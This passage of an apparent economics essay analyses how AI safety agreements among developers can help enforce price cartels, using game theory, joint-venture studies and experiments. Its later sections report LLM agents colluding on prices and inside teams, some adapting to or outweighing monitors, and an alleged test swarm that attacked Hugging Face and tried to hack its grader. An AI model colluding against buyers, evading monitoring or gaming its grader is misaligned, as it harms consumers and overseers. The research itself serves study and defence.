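Suppose these difficulties disappear and the public forms a lobby. In the trade model, Goldberg and Maggi find that the government chooses free trade if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, because the lobbies' joint interest is then the same as society's. Organising everybody therefore removes the harm caused by the policy, but the lobbies still make payments. Suppose an official who cares only about payments decides whether the developers may raise prices. The developers will offer up to 6 for permission, so the public must offer 6 to prevent it. The public ends up with 12, which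 is better than the 8 it would get without a lobby but worse than the 18 it would get if the official took no money. In the trade model, the size of the payments depends on how the decision is made and on the particular numbers, so Goldberg and Maggi make no simple prediction about it. In a related model, *Common Agency and Coordination* (1997) finds that when lobbies can compete with payments that do not distort the economy, the government captures all the gain available to the lobbies.

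The prospect of payment can also create new harms. The seller in the patent example collected 12 for leaving the patent unused. If inventing it had cost her 5, she would have made a profit of 7 from an invention whose use would destroy more value than it created. A law prohibiting the sale would have saved the firms 12 and removed her reason to spend the 5.

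## How a safety agreement can help enforce a cartel

If the three developers expect to face the same choices repeatedly, they may be able to keep both the safety agreement and the price agreement without a fine or a binding contract, even though each developer would break either agreement in a single round. The safety agreement can also help sustain the price agreement.

### How the future can replace a contract

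Suppose the developers agree to take care in every round, and to stop taking care for good if any of them neglects it. A developer that keeps the agreement gets 5 in every round, while one that breaks it gets 6 once and nothing afterwards. Whether the extra 1 is worth taking depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a developer values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees a 20 per cent chance that a breakthrough will end the competition before then, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

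Keeping the agreement is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + ..., or 5/(1 − δ), which is at least 6 if δ is at least 1/6. The threat to stop taking care is credible because neglect is each developer's best choice in any round once cooperation has ended. The threat would not work if everyone knew which round was the last. Nobody would take care in that round, so nobody would have a reason to take care in the one before, and so on back to the first.

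The same kind of threat can support many other agreements. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and it applies to repeated games with no known end whose players care enough about the future. Under mild conditions, any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him.

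For the developers that least amount is 0, so the theorem covers many agreements besides universal care. For example, two developers could take care in every round while the third never does. The careful two would get 2 each and the third would get 6. A careful developer that stopped would get 3 once and then nothing, so this agreement holds if δ is at least 1/3. All three could instead take care only every second round, which holds if δ is at least about 0.41. They could also neglect care and keep prices high. Developers patient enough to enforce a safety agreement can usually enforce many other agreements too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the one that is best for the public.

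### Firms that meet in several markets

Economists had long suspected that firms compete less fiercely when they meet in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) derives conditions under which this is true. A firm that cheats its rivals in one market may lose their cooperation in all of them. This threat does not necessarily make the firm more reliable, because a firm that expects such a punishment will, if it cheats at all, cheat in every market at once.

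Suppose the developers sell two products. On each, a high price is worth 2 per round to every developer, and undercutting brings 3 for one round. A developer that undercuts on both products gains 2 instead of 1, but loses 4 instead of 2 in every later round. The gain and the loss both double, so the developers still need a discount factor of at least 1/3. In Bernheim and Whinston's general version, identical firms with constant unit costs compete in identical markets, and meeting in more than one market does not affect whether they can sustain high prices.

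Meeting in more than one market helps firms collude when one of the markets gives them more reason to cooperate than they need there. Suppose two national firms share one market and also compete with a local firm in another. Each market yields a total profit of 1 per round at the high price. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, and profits in that market then fall to zero. If the firms split each market equally, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1/2 in the market with two firms and 2/3 in the market with three.

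At a discount factor of 0.6, the local firm will cooperate only if it gets at least 0.4 of its market, which is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1, as much as it could get by cheating. That leaves 0.3 for each national firm, which would not be enough by itself. But each also earns 0.5 in the other market, and its total of 0.8 per round is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2, as much as it could get by cheating in both markets. The agreement just holds, and the local firm gets the largest share of its market because it has no profits elsewhere to lose.

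These calculations assume that a firm cares only about its total profit. Spagnolo (1999) points out in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* that taxes, financing problems and managers' pay can make extra profit worth less to a firm that is already doing well. Multimarket contact can then help firms collude even when the markets are identical. In the example with two products, a manager whose bonus stops growing at a profit of 4 gains nothing by undercutting on both, since collusion already brings in 4.

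Airlines offer some evidence that meeting in many markets helps firms coordinate prices. In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto and Williams (2014) estimated that carriers with little contact do not cooperate on fares, while those that meet in many markets coordinate almost perfectly. They inferred this from a model of how airlines set fares, not from observed agreements.

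Laboratory results are more mixed. *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Laferrière and colleagues in which people played two repeated prisoners' dilemmas. Contact did not increase cooperation on average, but people tended to cooperate in both games or in neither. In an older experiment by Phillips and Mason, contact made collusion easier in the market where it was otherwise harder, but made it more difficult in the other market.

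### The developers over many rounds

Dealing with each other on both safety and prices can help developers enforce a cartel because the two agreements differ in their future value. A developer that breaks either agreement gains 1 in that round, but future cooperation on safety is worth more than twice as much to it as future cooperation on prices.

| Agreement | Gain from breaking it | Loss in every later round | Lowest discount factor at which it holds |
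|---|---|---|---|
| Care alone | 1 | 5 | 1/6 |
| High prices alone | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both, if any breach ends both | 2 | 7 | 2/9 |

If the discount factor is 1/4, a loss of 1 in every later round is equivalent to a loss of 1/3 today. A developer that undercuts gains 1 and loses only 2/3, so the price agreement can't hold on its own. A developer that neglects care gains 1 and loses 5/3, so the safety agreement holds with a surplus of 2/3. If any breach ends both agreements, a developer that breaks both gains 2 and loses 7/3, so it does better by keeping both.

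When the discount factor is between 2/9 and 1/3, therefore, the cartel survives only because breaking it would also end safety cooperation. If the developers always choose the most profitable combination they can enforce, the public gets 0 when their discount factor is below 1/6, 18 when it is between 1/6 and 2/9, and 8 when it is higher. The public is best off when developers are patient enough to keep a safety agreement but too impatient to add a cartel to it. If developers in this middle range wrongly believed they could sustain both and linked them, both would collapse.

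The punishment also hurts the public. When a developer undercuts, prices fall, but the other developers stop taking care, so the public ends up with 0 instead of 18.

With other numbers, the cartel helps enforce the safety agreement. If care costs 6 instead of 4, each developer gets 3 when all take care and 6 when it alone does not, so the safety agreement needs a discount factor of at least 1/2. A combined agreement on safety and high prices needs only 4/9. If the discount factor is between 4/9 and 1/2, a government that broke up the cartel would also end the safety agreement, and the public's payoff would fall from 8 to 0. Competitors who ask for permission to cooperate on prices for the sake of safety could be describing this case, but it arises only if the safety agreement is harder to keep than the price agreement.

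### What an outside fine changes

Now suppose a regulator again charges developers 2 for neglecting care, and care still costs 4. Taking care is then each developer's best choice in every round, whatever the others do, so none can credibly threaten to stop. A developer that undercuts gets 8 once and 5 in every later round, instead of 7 throughout. It loses only the 2 per round from high prices, so the cartel again needs a discount factor of at least 1/3.

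When the developers' discount factor is between 2/9 and 1/3, the fine raises the public's payoff from 8 to 18, even though the developers would have taken care without it. The fine prevents them from enforcing the cartel by threatening to stop taking care. Above 1/3, the fine does not affect the public's payoff, because the cartel can hold without that threat.

This illustration assumes that there are three identical developers that cannot pay each other, that payoffs stay the same in every round, and that no round is known to be the last. It also assumes that the regulator detects all neglect and that developers see every breach as soon as the round ends. After a breach, each developer is assumed to return permanently to what is best for it in a single round.

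The result with the fine depends heavily on this assumption about punishment. Suppose that after an undercut, all three developers charge low prices and neglect care for one round, pay their fines, and then go back to care and high prices. If one of them doesn't take part, they repeat the punishment. Each gets −2 in the punishment round. A developer that took care instead would get −1 but would face the punishment again. With this threat, the cartel can hold at a discount factor as low as 1/9, lower than without the fine.

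The developers would have to neglect care openly and all at once, which a regulator would be unlikely to ignore. If the fine is 5 or more, this particular punishment no longer helps a cartel whose discount factor is below 1/3. A fine just large enough to deter one developer acting alone may therefore be too small to stop the cartel from using neglect of care as a punishment.

Slow detection has the same effect as impatience. If developers value each month's profit at 90 per cent of the previous month's, and a breach takes a year to detect, the effective discount factor is 0.9^12, or about 0.28. Neglected testing is usually harder to detect than a price cut. If nobody could detect it, the developers would have no safety cooperation to lose, and the cartel would again need a discount factor of at least 1/3. Publishing each developer's safety record can therefore make a safety agreement possible,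 but without an outside penalty for neglect, it also lets developers threaten to end safety cooperation if one of them cuts its price.

The threat to end safety cooperation has its own weakness, because the other developers would each lose 5 in every round by carrying it out. After an undercut, all three would be better off if they forgave the breach and started again. Developers who can talk to each other may well agree to forgive, and one that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its word.

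### Research partners and prices

No study has measured whether safety agreements lead to price-fixing, but economists have examined a similar question about research joint ventures. The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 encourages firms, including competitors, to form these ventures and share what they learn. If a registered venture faces an antitrust case, the court must weigh its benefits against its harms, and if the members lose, they pay actual damages instead of triple damages.

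Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked for signs of collusion in the market shares of firms that belonged to joint research ventures. If a venture only reduces its members' costs, they should sell more and take customers from other firms. If the members mainly collude, they sell less at higher prices and lose customers to other firms. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests that collusion outweighs the cost savings, and the test needs no data on prices or costs. Their 2010 working paper started from 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 and compared an average of 430 members a year with about 5,400 other firms.

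On average, joining a venture had no clear effect on market share. Firms that did not meet a direct competitor in any venture gained 3.4 percentage points. For firms that did, the effect depended on the size of their network, meaning how many competitors they met across all their ventures. The quarter with the smallest networks had no significant change, the middle half lost 0.9 points, and the quarter with the largest networks lost 2.8. The estimated danger point was a network covering 18 per cent of a firm's direct competitors, and 198 of the 678 firms that ever joined a venture with a competitor exceeded it.

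Large networks might also lose market share because they are hard to manage. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at ventures among firms that do not compete, and found that members of medium-sized and large networks gained market share. This rules out poor management only if ventures among competitors and non-competitors are equally hard to run. Firms that expect to lose customers might also be more likely to join, so the researchers used earlier patents and company size to help separate the effect of joining from the reasons firms join.

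Competitors might also have agreed to do less research, which could lose them customers even if they never discussed prices. Duso and colleagues control for research spending, which reduces this concern but may not remove it, since an agreement can also change what the money is spent on. A pact to slow development could also reduce its members' market shares in this way.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) uses a change in antitrust policy to test whether firms join research ventures to collude. In 1993 the US Department of Justice made amnesty automatic for the first company to report a cartel, if no investigation had begun. This made cartels riskier because any member could now gain by confessing first, but it didn't change the scientific benefits of joint research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected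 their decisions to join.

Sovinsky estimated that the probability of joining a venture fell by an average of 41 per cent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 per cent in telecommunications and 33 per cent in petroleum refining. The estimates varied widely, from 21 to 90 per cent for computers and semiconductors alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Sovinsky and Helland estimated an average drop of 30 per cent.

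Congress also extended the law's protection to joint production in 1993, but that should have made ventures more attractive, so it cannot explain the fall. Fines for price-fixing rose sharply in the same years, which may have made honest firms more nervous about meeting their competitors at all, and telecommunications companies faced new rules from 1996. Comparing behavior before and after the policy cannot fully separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

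Some firms have both joined research ventures and fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron, which had also taken part, sought amnesty. Sovinsky notes that these companies had belonged to research ventures, and that Micron was a member of the semiconductor consortium SEMATECH. Their membership does not show that the research led to the price-fixing, since companies in a small industry have many other chances to meet.

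If research ventures do encourage collusion, they could do so in several ways. Members may threaten to end a valuable project if someone undercuts the others' prices, as in the developers' example. They may also use meetings to talk about prices, show by their behavior in the venture that they can be trusted, or end up with similar costs, which makes it easier to agree on a price. The remedy depends on how the venture encourages collusion. Holding safety talks through an intermediary would make it harder to discuss prices, but the developers could still threaten to end safety cooperation. However, Sovinsky cites theoretical work by Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki in which developing a product jointly makes collusion less stable.

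### Testing the link in the laboratory

Experiments can control who can cooperate and on what. In Suetens (2008), *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, 114 students played in 57 fixed pairs, each running a company. They chose prices in each of 35 rounds and decided every five rounds how much to invest in lowering their costs. Some pairs could sign a binding contract on investment, but nobody could discuss prices or make a contract about them.

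The table shows how far prices rose, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises the pair's joint profit.

| Who benefits from the research | No contracts allowed | Contracts allowed but not signed | Contract signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company that pays for it | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Both companies equally | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

Pairs chose whether to sign, so those that signed may already have been more cooperative. Suetens therefore looked at the 20 pairs that had a contract in some periods but not in others, and found that the same people colluded more when they had one. Their trust in each other may still have changed during the game and affected both whether they signed and whether they colluded. In the last round before each new investment decision, pairs that had the option of a contract but hadn't signed one charged lower prices than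 pairs that had never had the option. Suetens suggests that they may have been punishing each other for failing to agree on research.

Prices fell in the final round, when nobody had future cooperation to lose, so at least part of the collusion was strategic. In an extra version of the experiment, players got a new partner every five rounds. They colluded less overall, but still colluded more when they had signed a contract than when they had not. This version had only five independent groups, so it is weak evidence by itself.

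Hinloopen and colleagues avoided self-selection by comparing groups that could make binding price agreements in one market with groups that couldn't. They looked at prices in a second market, where the same people competed without any agreement. When two people met only once, 63 per cent of second-market prices were above the competitive level in groups that could make agreements in the first market, compared with 40 per cent in groups that couldn't. The difference disappeared if the agreements were not binding or if players faced somebody new in the second market.

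Players who meet only once cannot punish each other later, so the discount factor cannot explain this result. Hinloopen and colleagues attribute it to people returning a favor, and they found no effect among players who cared only, or almost only, about their own earnings. They also found no overall effect with three players, or with two who met repeatedly. So it is unclear how much of the effect would remain among three large companies whose managers answer to shareholders.

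An experiment by Hans-Theo Normann and colleagues, which Hinloopen and colleagues also summarise, is the closest test of the threat itself. In it, competing firms could form a group to buy their supplies together. This legal cooperation led to collusion on the prices they charged only when the group could exclude members, and so punish those who had departed from an earlier collusive agreement. A safety body that lets its members expel each other at will could give them a similar power.

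### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Computer programs can substitute for a contract even without repetition. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who each submit a program to act for them in a single round, where every program can read the others' text before it acts. The developers could each submit this program: "If the other two programs are identical to this one, take care and charge a high price. Otherwise, neglect care and charge a low price."

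If all three developers submit this program, each gets 7. If one submits anything else, even a program that differs only in its pricing rule, the other two respond with low prices and neglect, and it can get no more than 0. No developer gains by changing its program alone, so the deal holds even in a single round, however little the developers value the future. A small change to the program's text would make the same method enforce care with low prices.

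In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved that when two players can make voluntary commitments that depend on each other's, any payoffs they could jointly produce can arise in equilibrium, provided that neither gets less than he could guarantee himself alone. This is very similar to the folk theorem, except that the game lasts only one round. The players must be able to verify each other's commitments, and neither may change a commitment once the other has relied on it.

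Such commitments would also weaken the protection that fining neglect provides. With the fine of 2, the developers could still use programs that always take care and charge a high price only if the other two developers submit the same program. A developer that submitted a different program would get at most 5 instead of 7. The cartel would then hold at any discount factor, including those below 1/3, without any threat to safety.

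## What changes when AI agents negotiate

Tennenholtz's programs carry out rules written in advance. AI agents built on language models can also propose a deal, negotiate its terms and act on it. Ghaemi argues in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that this use of language makes a cartel easier to set up, monitor and enforce. It could help agents with safety agreements in the same ways.

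Cheaper side deals cost the principal money even if nobody makes one. In the inspector example, silence is worth 10 to a supplier and half of any bribe is lost, so the principal pays the inspector 5 for his proof. If AI agents could arrange the bribe with only a tenth lost, she would have to pay him 9, and her gain from the proof would fall from 5 to 1.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes six tools that AI may soon make possible. Three help groups reach decisions, negotiate through AI delegates and settle disputes. Another finds people with matching interests, and the last two let AI systems examine confidential records, either for a partner in a deal or for a public oversight body.

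### Finding partners

Forethought imagines AI assistants that search in the background for people whose wishes and offers fit together. Safety researchers at rival companies could find each other this way, and so could bidders who want to rig an auction. Forethought sees no easy way to help official agreements without also helping side deals. If the data is widely visible, companies and states can use it for surveillance, and if it is completely private, criminals can find each other unnoticed.

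Outsiders might gain the most, because they are usually the most scattered. The 1,000 people who wanted to pay the developers for low prices could not make a deal that required everyone to pay, because some were almost certain to miss the organiser's message. If each had an AI delegate that missed one message in 100,000, they would all respond 99 times in 100, and the organiser could credibly make the deal depend on every payment. She would still have a problem with anyone who valued low prices at less than his share of the cost, or whose delegate claimed that he did.

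### An intermediary that can check what it hears

The theory already allows colluders to share information confidentially, so giving AI agents this ability changes less than it seems to. In Laffont and Martimort's model, each colluder privately reports its type to a third party, which has to leave the colluders information rents so that they don't lie. An intermediary that could verify these reports would not need to leave those rents, which would remove this obstacle to collusion.

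With Forethought's tool for confidential monitoring, two organisations would hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine one organisation's records, report its conclusions to both and delete the data. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the useful versions need very high reliability.

Two suppliers could use such an auditor to prove their costs to each other. In Che and Kim's design for three suppliers, the two local firms could then afford to bid half the lower of their two costs every time. This would cut the third supplier's average profit from 1/12 to 1/48. The buyer would still pay 1/2, so she would have no financial reason to intervene.

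The same auditor could help the official agreement by telling a regulator what another month of testing really costs a developer. The regulator would then not have to leave the developer a rent for revealing it. Safronov's guaranteed payoffs would hold if colluders exchanged information with each other, but not if an intermediary leaked an honest participant's type to them before they reported.

Competition law already covers some intermediaries of this kind. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes hub-and-spoke collusion, in which rivals pass sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data hub that may also recommend or set prices. Such an exchange can be illegal in the UK even if the rivals never contact each other directly. The CMA now offers leniency to companies that confess, and up to £250,000 to people who report illegal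 cartels.

Parties may lie even to a mediator that has no interest in collusion. In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, each party's delegate speaks to a neutral mediator, which searches for a deal that suits everyone. Forethought concedes that, because of "impossibility theorems", parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator unless they give up many good deals. In a public discussion, a reader asked why the parties should not accept that loss to make honesty the best policy. One reply named the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as the central example of these impossibility results.

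The theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, the ranges of their possible values overlap, and either can walk away. No bargaining procedure can then bring about every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy.

For example, if the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It achieves 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gains from trade. A cleverer mediator can't improve on this, because the limit applies to every procedure.

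The replies included several possible ways to avoid the theorem's result. Real people may not calculate well enough to exploit a complicated procedure, reputation and repeated dealings may discourage lies, and more parties or issues may give a mediator more options. Nobody proved that these would be enough. Verification would help, since the theorem depends on each side's value being private. But verification also removes the rents that hinder colluders, so a tool that lets honest parties complete every worthwhile trade could let a cartel do the same.

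### Enforcement without a court

Forethought's AI adjudicators would examine the evidence in a dispute and could then automatically release money from escrow or impose a penalty. Forethought notes that their decisions need either legal recognition or a self-enforcing contract. An official agreement can use both, but a price-fixing deal has to rely on a self-enforcing contract because courts won't enforce it. Cheap escrow may therefore make more difference to the price-fixing deal.

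Suppose each of the three developers pays a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks an agreement. Undercutting the others on price gains a developer 1, so a deposit slightly above 1 keeps prices high even in a single round. Neglecting care also gains a developer 1, but if the adjudicator catches only one case in ten, the deposit has to be above 10. Cheaper arbitration therefore favours agreements about things that are easy to observe, such as prices. It helps the safety agreement most when safety work also becomes easier to verify.

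*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of binding agreements, points out that no outside mechanism can keep a sovereign country in an agreement it wants to leave. Among software agents, such mechanisms are easy to set up. They include escrow, bonds that an agent forfeits when it leaves, and shared protocols that carry out the agreement for everyone. The study also warns that its measure of efficiency includes only the parties to the agreement, so an agreement that is efficient for them may act as a cartel against everyone else.

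Verifiable commitments also help both kinds of deal, because AI agents that can inspect each other's instructions can use the conditional commitments described earlier to support either care or high prices. Current agents may not be very good at designing such deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a bargaining test in which self-interested agents wrote contracts ranging from natural-language to formal ones, and performed poorly when their positions were unequal.

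AI agents can also leave fuller records of their messages, bids and payments than people do. These records help a regulator who has access to them, but they also help a cartel if its members can use them to spot a price cut. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements until the European Commission made them stop.

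Better ways to prove facts can also undermine a mechanism that relies on secrecy. Ortner and Chassang's scheme, which keeps inspectors' pay secret, would lose its advantage if an AI auditor could confirm to a developer what an inspector is paid. An auditor that deletes its data after each report, as in Forethought's design, protects the client's secrets but leaves less evidence for anyone who later investigates a side deal.

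### Which tools favour defence

Forethought warns that its coordination tools could support price-setting, crime rings and coup plots. It also mentions AI companies colluding against the rest of society. It therefore calls for "defense-favoured" tools instead of faster progress on coordination in general, though it isn't yet confident which tools qualify.

Forethought argues for going ahead partly because it expects large benefits, including helping the rest of society organise against these abuses. It also thinks somebody will almost inevitably build the tools, perhaps with less attention to the risks. That is a good reason to influence their design, but a weaker reason to build them sooner.

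The order in which the tools become available could matter as much as their design. Forethought expects companies to pay for negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking tools because these save them money. Confidential monitoring and public oversight need larger investments and benefit more people, so they may depend on governments and donors. If so, groups of any kind will have tools for making deals before the public can use such oversight to see what the deals contain.

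A designer can decide whom an AI auditor serves by setting who chooses its questions and who receives its report. The design may leave both to the parties to a deal, or it may let a regulator add questions about prices and receive a copy. Forethought's proposal for democratic oversight takes the second approach. AI systems would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and pass serious discrepancies to human reviewers, without making all the records public.

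### When agents agree at someone else's expense

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether agents would collude if they could talk. Five buyers and five sellers, all AI agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the competitive price was $90. In the main comparison, sellers based on GPT-4.1 could message all the other sellers once per round in ten sessions and could not communicate in another ten. Their instructions did not suggest collusion.

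| Conditions for the sellers | Average price ($) | 95% interval | Total profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | 451 |
| Messages, with monitoring | 86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | 365 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | 96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | 378 |
| Messages, with both | 96.16 | 95.65–96.55 | 450 |

Sellers that could talk showed more intention to coordinate and asked for higher prices, which became more alike over time. Their average profit was lower, but the effects on profit and on the prices buyers paid are less certain because the intervals overlap. Higher prices with lower profit suggest fewer sales, so these agreements may have hurt the buyers without helping the sellers.

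In the monitored sessions, another agent read the sellers' messages, and the researchers warned the sellers that colluders would lose their trading licences. This lowered the average price by more than $4. But when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their margins were poor, the price rose above $96 and monitoring made almost no difference.

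Collusion may not fully explain the result under pressure, because each seller had a reason to hold out for a high price even if it expected no cooperation from the others. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues more generally that a high price does not prove that a cartel exists. In a cartel, the other members' response would make a price cut unprofitable. Agents that charge high prices because they have misread the market need a different remedy.

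A side deal can also hurt members of the same team. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that had to divide up work for a common goal, where two of the agents also had a private channel. It tested nineteen models and compared the pair's actions with what would have been best for the whole group. Most of the models colluded to some degree without being told to. In a version that did encourage collusion, two agents in a simulated classroom agreed to leave the heavy work on posters to the others and play a prank on the teacher.

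Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents often planned to collude in their messages and then chose harmless actions. An auditor who reads only the messages would therefore report some deals that never took effect, and one who looks only at the results would miss failed attempts.

Both studies suggest that a private channel is enough to start some side deals, even among agents that nobody told to collude. They are less useful for predicting how much harm agents would do in real companies. The tasks were simulations, no agent could lose real money or face criminal punishment, and newer models have since replaced those used in the market experiment.

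### Fines, informers and new identities

A written ban on collusion may do little without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents that ran competing companies and chose how much of two goods to produce. The agents could not talk to each other, but each could leave one of the goods mostly to its rival, giving buyers less choice. The researchers did 90 runs under each set of rules, using same-model and mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

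Without any rules, half of the runs ended in severe market division. Adding a written prohibition to the agents' instructions did not reliably improve the results. Under the third set of rules, a program monitored public market data and responded to suspicious patterns with warnings, then fines, then suspension. Severe cases fell to 5.6 per cent, and the average score on a scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

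Those scores measure how far the companies divided the market, and similar patterns trigger the penalties, so the agents may have learned partly to avoid the patterns. The scores also do not directly measure how much buyers gained. A real competition authority rarely sees every company's output in every round, and it can rarely suspend a company at once.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the same condition for deterrence as the one for the fines on neglect. The chance of a penalty times its size must be at least as large as the gain.

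Idowu and colleagues sort the ways people fight collusion into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and look for an equivalent of each for AI agents. A platform could fine an agent, take away some of its tools or exclude it. But an operator can copy a penalized agent, change it slightly and bring it back under a new name, so the penalty amounts to no more than the effort of starting again.

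One remedy is to make starting again expensive. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that agents controlling physical machines pay a deposit when they register. An agent loses its deposit if the system's manager verifies that it colluded, and the money goes towards rewards for agents that report others. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and informing to collect rewards. A group cannot profit this way if the reward is never more than the deposits its own members lose.

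Stable identities also help a cartel, because its members need to recognise an agent that has broken the deal. A platform could reduce this problem by showing the regulator each agent's permanent identity and rivals only a temporary one. Replacing a single agent may not be enough to end collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that, in one game, collusion often formed again around the remaining agent while the reward for it lasted. In the same game, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion once the reward had stopped.

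It is also harder to assign responsibility when AI agents collude. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to the people who ordered it. Idowu and colleagues point out that with AI agents it is hard to tell which part of a model or its training led to collusion, and that a fine may punish a company for behaviour it did not intend. Messages in which the agents agree on a price make the deal easier to prove, but they don't settle who is responsible for it. Ghaemi lists strict liability as a possible rule, which would make a company responsible without proof of intent.

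Agents may also adapt to enforcement by adding noise to their prices or coordinating in ways the monitor does not recognise. Random audits make this harder because the agents cannot predict when they will be checked. A platform can also change the number and mix of agents in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient agents kept prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, while four kept them 11 per cent above it and five 3 per cent. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing different language models does not reliably prevent it.

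Idowu and colleagues also describe Banerjee's 2023 proposal for making it profitable to undercut a cartel. The platform guarantees the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but pays only if the others punish that agent by cutting theirs. In the developers' example, undercutting brings 3 once and then nothing, while the cartel brings 2 in every round. If the platform guaranteed 2 in every later round, undercutting would be more profitable than staying in the cartel, however much the developer valued the future. If the others also threatened to stop taking care, the guarantee would have to cover the lost safety benefits too, which would raise it from 2 to 7 per round.

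All these measures require the platform to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Three agents that agree to a month of extra testing may exchange the same kinds of messages, and watch each other as closely, as three that agree on a price. A monitor that detects only coordination will flag both. Telling them apart also requires information about how each agreement affects people outside it.

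## The 2026 proposal to pace frontier AI development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, accusing them of illegally agreeing to do so. In the running example, care and high prices are separate choices, so a regulator can allow one and forbid the other. A slower pace of development, however, is a single choice that may both make AI safer and make customers wait longer for better products.

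### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents in a test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm behaving the same way could take over the internet.

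In his view a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about such dangers from the models of that time. They can learn a great deal from today's, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to halt training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
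- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares this step to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and calls it the key to verifying any promise about pace.

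The second step requires rivals to discuss how fast they develop their products. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated these talks "or at least" enabled them, as CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but it would not have to take part in them.

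Amodei's reason for acting together is the same as the hockey players'. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A joint slowdown looks less attractive to customers, because no developer is left to offer the better product sooner.

### Who agreed to what

The first replies were short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing is needed and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India points out in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither reply endorses the whole plan.

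Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement to delay release would be very different from one to slow development, because companies could keep using the new models themselves while customers waited. It would not have prevented the July attack, since roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

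Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and said the talks needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei may therefore both be right, because Lehane was describing safety talks, while Amodei's second step includes limits on pace.

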